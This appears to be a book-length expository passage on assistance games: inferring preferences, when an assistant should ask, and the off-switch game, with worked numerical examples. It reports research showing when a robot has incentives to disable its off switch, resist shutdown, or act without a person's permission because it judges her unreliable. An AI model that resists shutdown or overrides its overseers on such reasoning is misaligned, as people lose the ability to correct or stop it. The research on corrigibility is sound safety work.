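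In the block game, suppose 20% of people want the low shape and the robot's prior is correct. The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it is right 80% of the time. The pragmatic robot is always right with perfectly rational teachers. But when people aren't teaching the robot, those who want the tall shape put their block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then confidently builds the low one. It is right only 60% of the time with people who aren't teaching, so more than half of its users must be teaching for it to beat the literal robot. If only 5% of people wanted the low shape, about 90% would have to be teaching.

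Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the tile game data that Ho and colleagues had collected. The pragmatic robot used the model of teaching from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018), in which the person gets an extra reward for raising an observer's belief in the truth. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who were just playing than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. When people were trying to teach, the pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal robot, but the difference was not statistically significant. The safer reading is that the pragmatic robot had no advantage in the case it was designed for.

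One reason may be that people vary. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the people asked to teach, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of those who weren't. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. This variation explains only part of the result, since the pragmatic robot would still have been ahead at 90%. Real people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

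An obvious remedy is a human model that mixes teaching with ordinary play. This model predicted people's moves much better, but the robot inferred the rewards no more accurately. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with an example that is easily adapted to hot drinks. Of three tea lovers, two reach for the teapot and one for a mug. Of six coffee lovers, four reach for the coffee pot and two for a mug. A robot might start with equal priors for tea and coffee. If its model matches these frequencies exactly, it learns nothing from seeing someone reach for a mug. If its model wrongly has two thirds of coffee lovers reaching for a mug, it predicts behaviour worse but correctly leans towards coffee when it sees someone do so. That error happens to compensate for the wrong prior, so more accurate priors would remove the advantage, but the example still proves that better prediction does not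 guarantee better inference.

Human observers did somewhat better than Milli and Dragan's robot. In *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), people watched recordings from the tile game and judged which colours were safe. Their odds of answering correctly were about 1.5 times as high when the recorded player was teaching, and 1.14 times as high when they were told that the player was trying to communicate. These results suggest that the teacher's behaviour matters more than the learner's interpretation of it.

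### Accuracy or control

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, whether or not its human model is accurate. This is true in the block game when b is below ⅓. The literal robot then builds the tall shape whatever the person does, but the pragmatic robot lets the person choose either shape. When b is above ⅓, the two robots respond identically.

I think this argument works for people who know how the robot reads their moves or have time to learn. It doesn't answer Milli and Dragan's objection when someone puts a block at the side without meaning anything by it, because a more responsive robot also responds to accidental signals. Nobody has tested the block-building robot with real people, so we don't know how quickly they would learn what their moves signal to it.

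Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead, perhaps by keeping them simple. Another option is to train the teachers. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) had 20 novices demonstrate tasks to a robot arm. Half practised with a headset that showed them a good path, grip and speed, and the others practised the same amount without it. Every demonstration used for learning completed its task, but with the headset guidance switched off, robots that learned from the headset group succeeded more often, by an average of 63 percentage points at moving blocks and 55 at a longer task. Two months later, without further practice, the headset group still led by 24 points at reaching around an obstacle and 39 at picking up fruit. These robots copied movements and did not infer preferences, and experts had worked out beforehand which demonstrations suited them.

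## Asking, waiting and hedging

A machine can ask a person what they want when their actions don't make it clear. Questions take up people's time, so the machine has to work out when an answer is worth the interruption. An assistance game needs no special rule for this, because asking, waiting and settling for a compromise are all actions with expected rewards.

### What a question is worth

Suppose a software assistant has to buy its user a non-refundable ticket for either the morning or the evening train. The right ticket is worth 10 to the user and the wrong one −20. A question costs 2, and the user always answers it correctly. If p is the assistant's probability that the user wants the morning train, its options are worth:

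Buy the morning ticket: 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

Ask first: 10 − 2 = 8

At p = 0.8, buying is worth 4 and asking is worth 8, so the assistant should ask. It should also ask at any other p between 0.5 and about 0.93, where the value of buying, 30p − 20, reaches 8. Below 0.5, the evening ticket is the better guess, and the same reasoning applies to it.

The value of information is the expected reward of the best choice after the answer, minus the expected reward of the best choice now:

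VOI = E[max E[R | answer]] − max E[R]

where each maximum is over the available actions. For the tickets this is 10 − (30p − 20) = 30(1 − p), which is the chance of buying the wrong ticket times the 30 points between right and wrong. The assistant asks if this exceeds the cost of the question. If the wrong ticket were worth −200, the value would be 210(1 − p), and the assistant would ask until it was just over 99% sure. Higher stakes make it more careful without any change to its instructions.

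When the user cannot be reached, the assistant can hedge. If a flexible ticket, valid on both trains, is worth 5, the assistant should buy it whenever p is between 1/6 and 5/6. A good compromise also makes questions less valuable. At p = 0.8, the user's answer is worth 6 if the flexible ticket is unavailable and 10 − 5 = 5 if it is available.

A question is useful only if some possible answer would change what the assistant does. An assistant that already knows its user wants the morning train gains nothing by asking how strongly.

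Free information can't have a negative value. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves this for assistance games with language. Plotted against the machine's belief, the expected reward of any fixed action is a straight line, such as 30p − 20. The expected reward of the best action follows the upper edge of several such lines, so it is convex, like a V. An answer moves the belief up or down but leaves it unchanged on average, and the average height of a convex curve at two points is never below its height at their average. At p = 0.8, the best ticket is worth 4. The answer moves the belief to 1 or 0, and the best ticket is then worth 10.

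The proof requires that asking changes only what the machine knows. Asking can do harm if, for example, the last morning ticket sells while the user is thinking. The proof also requires that the probability the machine assigns to each answer match how often people actually give it.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant that estimates the value of asking and of acting. It lists several things the user might want, simulates how each kind of user would answer, and scores what it would do next. They tested it on cooking tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied about half of these preferences, nearly as many as an assistant that always asked, with one eleventh of the questions. When it also had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56–59%, about six percentage points more than the assistant that always asked. The examples probably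 explain the difference, since the two assistants performed about equally without them.

Other systems ask whatever reduces their uncertainty most. In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same small language model. The version that maximised information asked up to nine questions per conversation and never scored above 0.54 out of 1 for correctness. The version that used the value of information reached 0.55 with 5.6 questions. The gain in correctness is slight, and the main benefit is that users were asked fewer questions.

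Their method looks only one question ahead. Suppose a robot can bake a plain cake worth 0, or a walnut cream cake worth 10 if the guests eat both nuts and dairy and −20 otherwise. There is a 50% chance that they eat nuts and, independently, a 50% chance that they eat dairy. After one "yes", the walnut cake's expected value is still only 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so the robot would bake the plain cake whatever the answer, and the first question appears to have no value. Asking both questions would raise the expected reward by 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, but the robot will never ask the first one unless it considers asking both at once.

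### Acting as a way of asking

Suppose instead that the user can exchange a wrong ticket, at a total cost of 3. Buying the morning ticket is now worth 10 − 3(1 − p), which is more than 8.5 for any p above 0.5. Asking is still worth 8, so the assistant should always buy the likelier ticket and let the user exchange it if it is wrong.

Most research on clarifying questions assumes the conversation ends once the assistant has acted, so it ignores the possibility that the user will correct the assistant afterward. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users make corrections, their method reduced both the number of questions and the combined number of questions and corrections. Both numbers rose with every other method they tested on the same model.

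### Learning and acting in one plan

An assistant that settles every question before it starts work misses chances to help. The 2020 paper *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues, compares reward learning with assistance. Reward learning uses separate modules for inference and action, while assistance uses a single policy for both.

The paper's formal model starts from an assistance game and fixes the person's policy. The person's responses then become part of how the machine's environment changes, so the machine faces a POMDP in which θ is hidden, much as in Alan Fern's hidden-goal model.

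Reward learning is the special case of assistance in which a phase of pure communication comes before a phase of action, as in the apprenticeship version of CIRL. The first phase matters only because it shapes the beliefs about human preferences that the machine acts on in the second. An optimal assistant can do anything a reward learner can, and when communication and action are mixed, it can also follow plans that a reward learner cannot represent.

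In an interview with TalkRL, Shah illustrated this with a robot that has to bake Alice a pie while she is at the office. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. The best plan is to make the crust, wait for her to come home, ask about the filling and finish the pie. With invented numbers, suppose the right pie is worth 9 on time and 6 late, a wrong pie is worth 0, and she is equally likely to want each filling. Guessing is worth 3 on average. Waiting for Alice before starting is worth 6 because the pie is late. Making the crust first is worth 9 because the right pie is ready on time.

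A robot can often make progress before it knows a person's goal. An arm that helps someone reach for one of two cups side by side can move towards both. If it waited until it was confident, the person might already have picked one up.

An assistant also asks only what matters for its plans. Shah imagined a household robot that first asks when Alice likes to eat dinner, then what colour she would paint her house, and then where she would hide if aliens arrived from Mars. The robot would learn something about θ from every answer. But a robot that plans ahead would place almost no value on the Martian question, because the situation is so unlikely and it can ask later if a landing begins to look probable.

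A robot can also learn without asking questions. In another of Shah's examples, a robot is putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher when it sees Alice collecting ingredients for a pie, so it fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A reward learner could watch her bake one pie and help with the next, but it could not do both during the same pie.

One proposed fix is to alternate between the modules, with ten steps of learning and then ten of acting. Shah and colleagues argue that this doesn't work because the modules still do not share their plans. If the planning module treats the current belief as final, it gains nothing by leaving the pie unfilled until Alice comes home.

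The paper demonstrates these behaviours in small, simple environments. The behaviours show what an optimal assistant would do, and Shah told TalkRL that the paper deliberately did not address how to build one. He also distinguished how a system behaves from how people train it. Engineers could use human feedback to train a system that behaves like either design, so feedback during training does not by itself produce a machine that leaves the pie unfilled.

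### Why irreversible actions are different

Suppose a tidying robot finds a box of old letters, and there is a 95% chance that the owner doesn't want them. Throwing them away is worth 1 if she doesn't want them and −10 if she does, so the expected value is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. If the robot could never learn more, it should throw them away. But the owner can answer tomorrow, and the only downside to asking her is the delay, represented by a discount factor of 0.9. The robot will then throw the letters away only if she doesn't want them, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

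Now suppose the robot can put the box in the garage, which clears the room just as well, with a loss of 1 if somebody has to fetch it back. The expected value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the robot should do it today. It is just as uncertain about the letters as before, but tomorrow's answer can still change what happens to them, which it couldn't if the robot had thrown them away. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open option value.

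The trade-off between average reward and open options in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* can also be written as a penalty for side effects, which nobody has to add separately. Let q be the chance at each step that the person reveals the true reward function. Let V(s) be the total reward the machine could earn from state s if it knew the true reward function, averaged over all the possible ones. Let V₀ be the same average for the state it would now be in if it had followed some baseline policy, such as doing nothing. Until the person speaks, the machine should act as though each state were worth

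R̄(s) − q/(1 − q) × (V₀ − V(s))

where R̄(s) is the average reward and later steps count for less, by a factor of (1 − q)γ per step. The second term penalises lost options. Its weight is 1/9 if q is 0.1 and 1 if q is 0.5. If the person will never reveal anything, q is 0 and the penalty disappears, as it did for the letters.

The formula resembles attainable utility preservation, a method that Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli published in 2020. Their method penalizes any change, up or down, in how well the machine could pursue a set of randomly generated goals. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* tests it in two small grid worlds. In one, taking the direct route to the target pushes a crate permanently into a corner. In the other, a person paces up and down in the machine's way. After ten steps, each machine received a goal it had not seen before,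 and the score covered the time before and after the change.

The cautious machine beat an ordinary one on 78% of 1,000 random goals in the world with the crate, but on only 49% in the world with the pacing person. The paper doesn't explain the difference. In both worlds, the cautious machine did far better when the true goal was to reach the target without the side effect. It also lost little when the true goal was the exact opposite, so it had kept both possibilities open. The experiment supports the idea of preserving options, but the paper does not derive this penalty from the assistance game.

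Almost everything a machine does is irreversible in some respect (a baked pie can't be turned back into flour, for example), so it needs to know which changes people would regret. The state of a room can help it infer this, as with the carpet that had no footprints. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* gives the example of an unbroken vase in Alice's house, which suggests that she wants it intact. To make that inference, as Shah pointed out, the robot has to know that vases break easily and are hard to put back together.

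### Other kinds of caution

So far the assistant has maximised expected reward, and its caution has come only from the stakes and the probabilities. Some designers want more caution than that, such as the worst-case planning that kept the robot out of the lava. If a worst-case planner can't ask, it buys the flexible ticket even when there is a 99.9% chance that the user wants the morning train. The morning ticket is then worth 9.97 on average, so the planner loses almost 5 points per journey. If it can ask, it always does, whatever the probabilities, because the worst case is 8 points for asking and 5 for the flexible ticket.

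A softer rule, which Shah also mentioned to TalkRL, is to maximise a low percentile of the reward. Under a fifth-percentile rule, the assistant buys the flexible ticket at p = 0.94 but the morning ticket at p = 0.96, because the mistake then has only a 4% chance and the rule ignores the worst 5% of outcomes. The choice is the same whether the mistake is worth −20 or −20 million.

A machine that maximises a person's expected utility already respects that person's dislike of risk. Russell traces expected value back to the theologian Antoine Arnauld in the seventeenth century, and credits Daniel Bernoulli in the eighteenth with replacing money by utility, an internal measure of value. Someone who would rather have £50 than a coin toss for £100 gets less utility from the second £50 than from the first, so a machine maximising their expected utility would also choose the £50. If θ correctly describes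 how a person ranks gambles, as Russell's first principle intends, extra risk aversion makes the machine more cautious than the person wants.

The best argument for extra caution is that θ may be wrong or incomplete. A machine that maximizes expected value protects only what has value under at least one of its hypotheses. A penalty on side effects may also protect things that nobody thought to include. Hadfield-Menell's thesis proposes keeping a machine's impact small as one remedy for incomplete objectives. But people often ask for irreversible changes, such as baking a pie or demolishing a shed, and a strong enough penalty blocks those as well. Designers also have to choose the penalty's weight and the baseline for measuring changes, and *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* calls the choice of baseline "more of an art than a science".

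### Pestering, poor answers and good odds

An assistant that underestimates the burden of a question will pester people. If it puts the burden at 0.1 instead of 2, it asks about the train until it is 99.7% sure. The burden also varies with the person and the moment. *When To Seek Help* (2024) models a robot's decision to ask a human supervisor for help as a POMDP in which the supervisor's trust is the hidden state. Asking can change that trust, which affects how the supervisor treats the robot later. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains a robot on recorded episodes to request help only when the help is likely to be useful.

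People also give wrong answers, especially to questions they haven't thought about. Suppose the user names the right train only 90% of the time. Following the answer is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, or 5 after subtracting 2 for asking, so the assistant should stop asking once p passes 5/6. If p is above 0.9, even a free question is useless, because the assistant would still buy the morning ticket if the user said "evening". An assistant that wrongly assumes its user is always right will ask too often and trust the answers too much. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that their method worked fairly well with an inattentive simulated user, but they have not yet tested it with real people.

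Even with accurate probabilities, a machine that maximizes expected value will risk a mistake when the odds are good enough. At p = 0.95, buying the ticket is worth 8.5 and asking is worth 8, so the assistant buys without asking. One user in twenty gets the wrong ticket, for an average gain of half a point. This is the correct choice if the numbers are right. If the wrong train would make one user miss a funeral, worth −1,000, the assistant should ask unless it is at least 99.8% sure. But if it still values the wrong ticket at −20, it will buy without asking when it is only 94% sure.

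## Letting a person correct the machine or switch it off

The ticket assistant decides when to ask, so its user also needs a way to stop it. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". But as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

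In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues looked for a way to adjust a fixed objective so that the machine would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reports that this approach produced, at best, a machine indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. The paper proposes making the machine uncertain about what the person wants, so that it treats her use of the switch as evidence.

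### Three moves

In the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, for example by disabling the switch and going ahead. This is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

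The robot's objective is the person's utility, so this is a small assistance game. The incentive to defer, Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the robot go ahead with an action worth U. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a fuller version, which adds a shutdown instruction to every act in an assistance game and lets the robot block or cause its own shutdown. Shutdown there works like an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task, just as shutdown has a fixed value of 0 in the simpler game.

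Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from *Human Compatible*. A robot is wondering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. Suppose the robot proposes the hotel and waits, and Alice is rational, meaning that she approves exactly when the booking is worth at least 0 to her. There is a 60% chance that she approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Waiting is therefore worth

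0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

and Δ = 18 − 10 = 8. The 8 comes entirely from bad bookings that Alice prevents, since there is a 40% chance of avoiding an average loss of 20.

The robot still has a reason to wait when it is fairly sure she wants the hotel, but a weaker one. If the possible values run from −10 to +90, booking at once is worth 40 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the incentive to wait falls to 0.5.

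Alice's control of the switch helps the robot only because her decision depends on U. Suppose a faulty power supply cuts out half the time, whatever the hotel is worth. In the first example, booking at once is worth 10 to the robot, while exposing itself to the fault is worth 5. The robot therefore has a reason to protect itself from power cuts, even though it leaves the switch to Alice.

### When the person makes mistakes

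Now suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 30 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 20 × ε = 18 − 26ε

This is more than 10 only if ε is below 8/26, or about 31%. If she makes mistakes more often than that, the robot does better to book without asking. The limit is much lower in the second example. Waiting is worth 40.5 − 41ε there, so the robot goes ahead alone if the error rate is just over 1.2% or higher.

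A penalty for asking has a similar effect. If Alice never errs, the robot in the first example should ask as long as the penalty is less than 8. If she errs 10% of the time, it should ask only if the penalty is less than 5.4.

These limits have a simple interpretation. Waiting and acting at once lead to different results only when Alice refuses, so

value of waiting − value of acting = −P(refusal) × E[U | refusal]

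Waiting is better than acting exactly when the action would have a negative expected value after a refusal. So the robot lets Alice stop it only if it would have chosen to stop anyway once she refused. Suppose the possible values run from −10 to +90 and she errs 5% of the time. If she refuses, there is still a 32% chance that she would like the hotel. She would gain 45 on average if she liked it and lose only 5 if she didn't, so the booking is worth about +11 after her refusal, and a robot free to ignore her would make it.

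Neth uses such cases to distinguish deference from learning. A robot may prefer to hear Alice's answer when asking carries no penalty, but deferring also commits it to doing what she says, and that commitment can lower its expected reward.

Alice's answer could mislead the robot if, for example, it mishears her or she is lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically. Designers could build a robot that assigns zero probability to all of these possibilities. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, point out that such a robot would always defer, because its deference depends on whether it believes the person is rational. ("Corrigible" means willing to let people correct it or switch it off.) But if Alice approved a harmful plan by mistake, the robot would take her approval as proof that the plan was good and might draw further false conclusions from it. Neth adds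 that a machine with such a poor model of human psychology would be bad at many of the tasks people would want it for.

Neth's other objection is that some machines might avoid information even when it is accurate and free. The theorem that free information cannot have a negative expected value assumes a machine that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A machine that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may prefer to stay ignorant because evidence is sometimes misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a realistic machine should allow for some chance that it will update wrongly. Any such chance, however small, makes it rational to refuse free information in some situations. The objection doesn't show that these exceptions are common, and I find the argument from human error more worrying because everybody makes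 mistakes.

### The general theorems

The hotel example is a special case of the first theorem in "The Off-Switch Game". If the person is rational, Δ is never negative. If the robot also considers it possible that the action is good and possible that it is bad, Δ is positive, and waiting is the only best move. The reason is that a rational person turns U into the larger of U and 0, and

Δ = min(E[loss avoided], E[gain kept])

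The robot compares waiting with acting at once if the action looks good on average, and with switching itself off if it looks bad. In the first case, Δ is the average loss avoided by waiting, where the loss is −U when U is negative and 0 otherwise. In the second, Δ is the average gain kept by waiting, where the gain is U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. For the hotel, the average loss is 8 and the average gain is 18, so the action looks good on average and Δ is 8.

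The second theorem allows for human error. It assumes that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Then

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

C is the event that the person corrects the robot by overruling its best guess. She does this by switching the robot off if μ is positive, or by letting it go ahead if μ is negative. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if these corrections were random.

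The first term is what the robot gains because the person's decisions are not random. The slope of π, π′(U), measures how much more likely she is to approve the action when it is worth slightly more to her. Its average over the robot's belief measures how responsive she is to her own interests. The variance σ² measures how uncertain the robot is about the action's value to her. If either the average slope or the variance is zero, the first term is zero and the robot has no positive incentive to wait.

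The proof uses a standard fact about normal distributions: E[U × π(U)] = μ × E[π(U)] + σ² × E[π′(U)]. Subtracting the larger of μ and 0 gives Δ. If μ is positive, Δ is the variance term plus −μ × (1 − E[π(U)]), where 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability that the person switches the robot off. If μ is negative, Δ is the variance term plus μ × E[π(U)], where E[π(U)] is the probability that she lets the robot go ahead. In both cases, the term added to the variance term equals −|μ| × P(C).

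As an example, take a normal belief with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, which is close to the original hotel example. Suppose Alice is Boltzmann-rational, so that π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−βU)). (The paper uses β for the inverse of this quantity, so that 0 means perfect rationality.) If the booking is worth 10 to her, she approves it 73% of the time when β is 0.1 and 52% of the time when β is 0.01. The two terms are then:

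| Alice | Gain from her responsiveness | Loss if corrections were random | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 11.3 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| β = 0.1 | 9.9 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| β = 0.01 | 2.2 | 4.8 | −2.6 |

Alice's mistakes do little harm as long as she makes them mainly when not much is at stake. In the last row, her answers are so close to random that the robot should book the hotel itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that is sometimes the right result. They imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no one else in the car. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. But the theorem also applies to an adult whom a machine wrongly considers incompetent.

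Real beliefs are often not normal, and people don't always make the kind of mistakes that the Boltzmann-rational model assumes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that for any belief and any pattern of errors, the robot needs only five numbers. These are the probability p that the action is good, its average value G if it is good, its average value −L if it is bad, and the probabilities r₊ and r₋ that the person decides correctly in each case. The value of waiting is

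p × r₊ × G − (1 − p) × (1 − r₋) × L

For the hotel, p is 0.6, G is 30 and L is 20, so booking without asking is worth 18 − 8 = 10. If Alice always accepts a hotel she would like but is too polite to refuse half of those she wouldn't, asking is worth 18 − 4 = 14, so the robot should still ask her. If she always refuses a bad hotel but also turns down half the good ones out of caution, asking is worth only 9, so the robot should book without asking. If she approved everything, asking would be worth 10, the same as booking without asking. Asking is therefore worse than booking without asking only if Alice mistakenly refuses some good hotels, since mistaken approvals can at most remove the benefit of asking.

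### Certain machines and artificially uncertain ones

If the robot is certain what the action is worth, there is nothing left to average. Writing u for the known value, the definition of Δ becomes

Δ = π(u) × u − max(u, 0)

For a good action, Δ is −u × (1 − π(u)), the expected loss from the person wrongly refusing. For a bad action, it is −|u| × π(u), the expected loss from her wrongly approving. (The paper prints these two cases the wrong way round, but its conclusion agrees with the versions here.) Neither can be positive, so a robot that is certain of an action's value never gains by waiting. If it is sure that a hotel is worth 10 and believes Alice has a 1% chance of wrongly refusing it, Δ is −0.1 and it books without asking. The robot's incentive to wait therefore tends to disappear as it learns what she wants.

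Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, obtain the same result for a robot that has to learn preferences from data. The person first sends the robot a list of choices, such as which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto. The robot estimates her utility function from the list, then adopts a new recipe, keeps the old one or leaves the decision to her.

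They ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 error-prone choices, and compared four ways of making the estimate. One method kept only the most probable utility function, much as an ordinary neural network would, and a robot using it never deferred. The other three tracked the remaining uncertainty with different degrees of accuracy and made broadly similar decisions. This suggests that even a rough measure of uncertainty is much better than none.

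Making a robot as uncertain as possible makes it less useful, though it may seem safest. Suppose one of two hotels is worth 30 to Alice and the other is worth −20. The evidence gives an 80% chance that she would prefer the first, and the robot has time to propose only one. If it uses the evidence, it proposes the first hotel, and a rational Alice gets 0.8 × 30 = 24 on average. Acting at once would give her 20, so Δ is 4.

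If the designers make the robot treat its evidence as worthless, it calculates that waiting is worth 15 and acting is worth 5, so Δ rises to 10. But it now chooses its proposal at random, so Alice gets only 15 on average. If there were ten hotels and she liked only one, ignoring evidence that was 80% reliable would reduce her average from 24 to 3.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where the robot received a noisy estimate of a customer's preferences. The customer did best when the robot was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. Making the robot more uncertain strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't secure an off switch by adding noise to the robot's beliefs without making the robot less useful.

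### Repeated decisions and divided preferences

The original game ends after one decision. Freedman and Gleave show why this matters with a game of 100 rounds, in which one action is worth −1 and another +1. In the first round, the robot proposes the bad action and the person tells it to switch off. The robot correctly concludes that the action was bad, but if it switches off, it loses 99 chances to find something better. It does best by staying on, doing nothing for the rest of the round and proposing the other action in the next.

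Because the person can only say "go ahead" or "switch off", the robot can't tell whether she dislikes this particular action or wants the robot to stop altogether. Freedman and Gleave add a third answer, "wait", which is an instruction to drop the proposal but stay on. A rational person who wants to hear other proposals will use it. If she tells the robot to switch off instead, the robot can infer that it has nothing better to offer and no reason to stay on.

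Longer tasks also make human error more likely, because people find it harder to judge a plan with many steps than a single action. To prevent this, people could approve only plans in which the machine asks for permission at every step, but the number of questions would then grow with the length of the task. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether it should switch off each time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion, which would make it very safe but practically useless.

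If asking has a downside, the best robot will sometimes act without asking. It may still stop when told to, and in practice this could matter more than whether it asks first. When the robots in Freedman and Gleave's examples do not fully defer, they usually pause or do something cautious, and rarely carry out the action the person rejected. Freedman and Gleave suggest measuring deference by degrees, but they do not work out how much would be enough.

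A robot that is certain about a rational person's preferences is indifferent about deferring to them if doing so doesn't reduce its utility. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if sending a message reduces its utility even slightly, such a robot never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes.

A person may also be unable to rank the options. Two recipes may taste so similar that she can't tell which is better, so she names both. The expected value of deferring is then a pair of numbers, one for each recipe, with a small deduction for her indecision. Under a strict rule, an uncertain robot defers only if the lower number is at least as high as the value of its best alternative. A lenient rule requires this only of the higher number. The designer chooses which rule to use.

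A person may also care about several things that she can't combine into a single score. Suppose a hotel is more comfortable than staying with friends but more expensive. Neither option is better in both respects, so neither dominates the other. Benavoli and colleagues show that deferring to a rational person is never dominated. If the person makes mistakes, deferring is always dominated when the robot has no uncertainty, but when the robot is uncertain, the answer depends on the case. When neither option dominates, their result doesn't determine what the robot should do. They expect a robot to defer more often when it has to learn several utility functions, because several are harder to learn than one, but they have not proved this.

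The game also assumes that the person's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of new evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if there were another source, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself whether to act.

### When the machine has information the person lacks

So far the person has known everything relevant to her decision. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) consider what happens when the person and the machine each know something the other doesn't.

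In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
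|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the old system, while legacy code merely fails on the new one. Not running the code is worth 0.

Suppose the assistant always waits for permission. If she has version 1.0, the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The average over all four cases is

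(0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1

Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. She follows the same rule as before, and the average becomes

(3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75

This is the best joint policy, even though the assistant acts without asking a perfectly rational person half the time. If the assistant asked about legacy code, she would agree to it on version 2.0, where it fails, and refuse it on version 1.0, where it works. Asking therefore loses the +3 and still incurs the −1. Her refusal is reasonable because, as far as she knows, the code might crash her computer.

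If the assistant could tell her which kind of code it had, she would approve only the two combinations that work. The average would rise to 2, and the assistant could always wait. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, or knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't already know, there is a best joint policy in which it always defers. If instead the person knows nothing relevant that the assistant doesn't already know, there is a best joint policy in which the assistant never defers.

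This might suggest that giving the person more information always leads the assistant to defer more, but a second example shows that it can have the opposite effect. The operating system is now version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

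At first the person can see only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2. In the best joint policy, the assistant always waits for her answer, and she agrees only if the number starts with 2. The average payoff is then (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If the assistant ran type A without asking, it would gain 1 on version 1.0 but lose 2 on version 1.1.

Suppose she can now see the full version number. With version 1.1, the code is worth (−2 + 3)/2 = 0.5 on average, so she agrees to run it, and the loss of 2 from type A happens even if the assistant asks. With version 1.0, she still refuses because of the possible −5, which loses the +1 from type A. Asking about type A therefore no longer prevents any loss and only lets her refuse code that would have worked. The best assistant runs type A at once and asks only about type B, for an average of 8/6, or about 1.33. If it always asked, the average would be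 about 1.17.

More information never lowers the value of the best joint policy, but it can change which decisions the assistant should leave to the person. Garber and colleagues show that an assistant may also defer less after it loses some of its own information, or after it becomes able to send the person limited messages. They don't know how often this happens in practice.

The best joint policies are, by definition, the ones that earn the most for the person. Garber and colleagues say a person could still object to them, because the payoffs may not include everything she cares about. In the file-deletion game, for instance, the payoffs don't include any value for having a say over what runs on her own computer. If she cares about that, the payoff of 1.75 overstates how well the assistant has served her.

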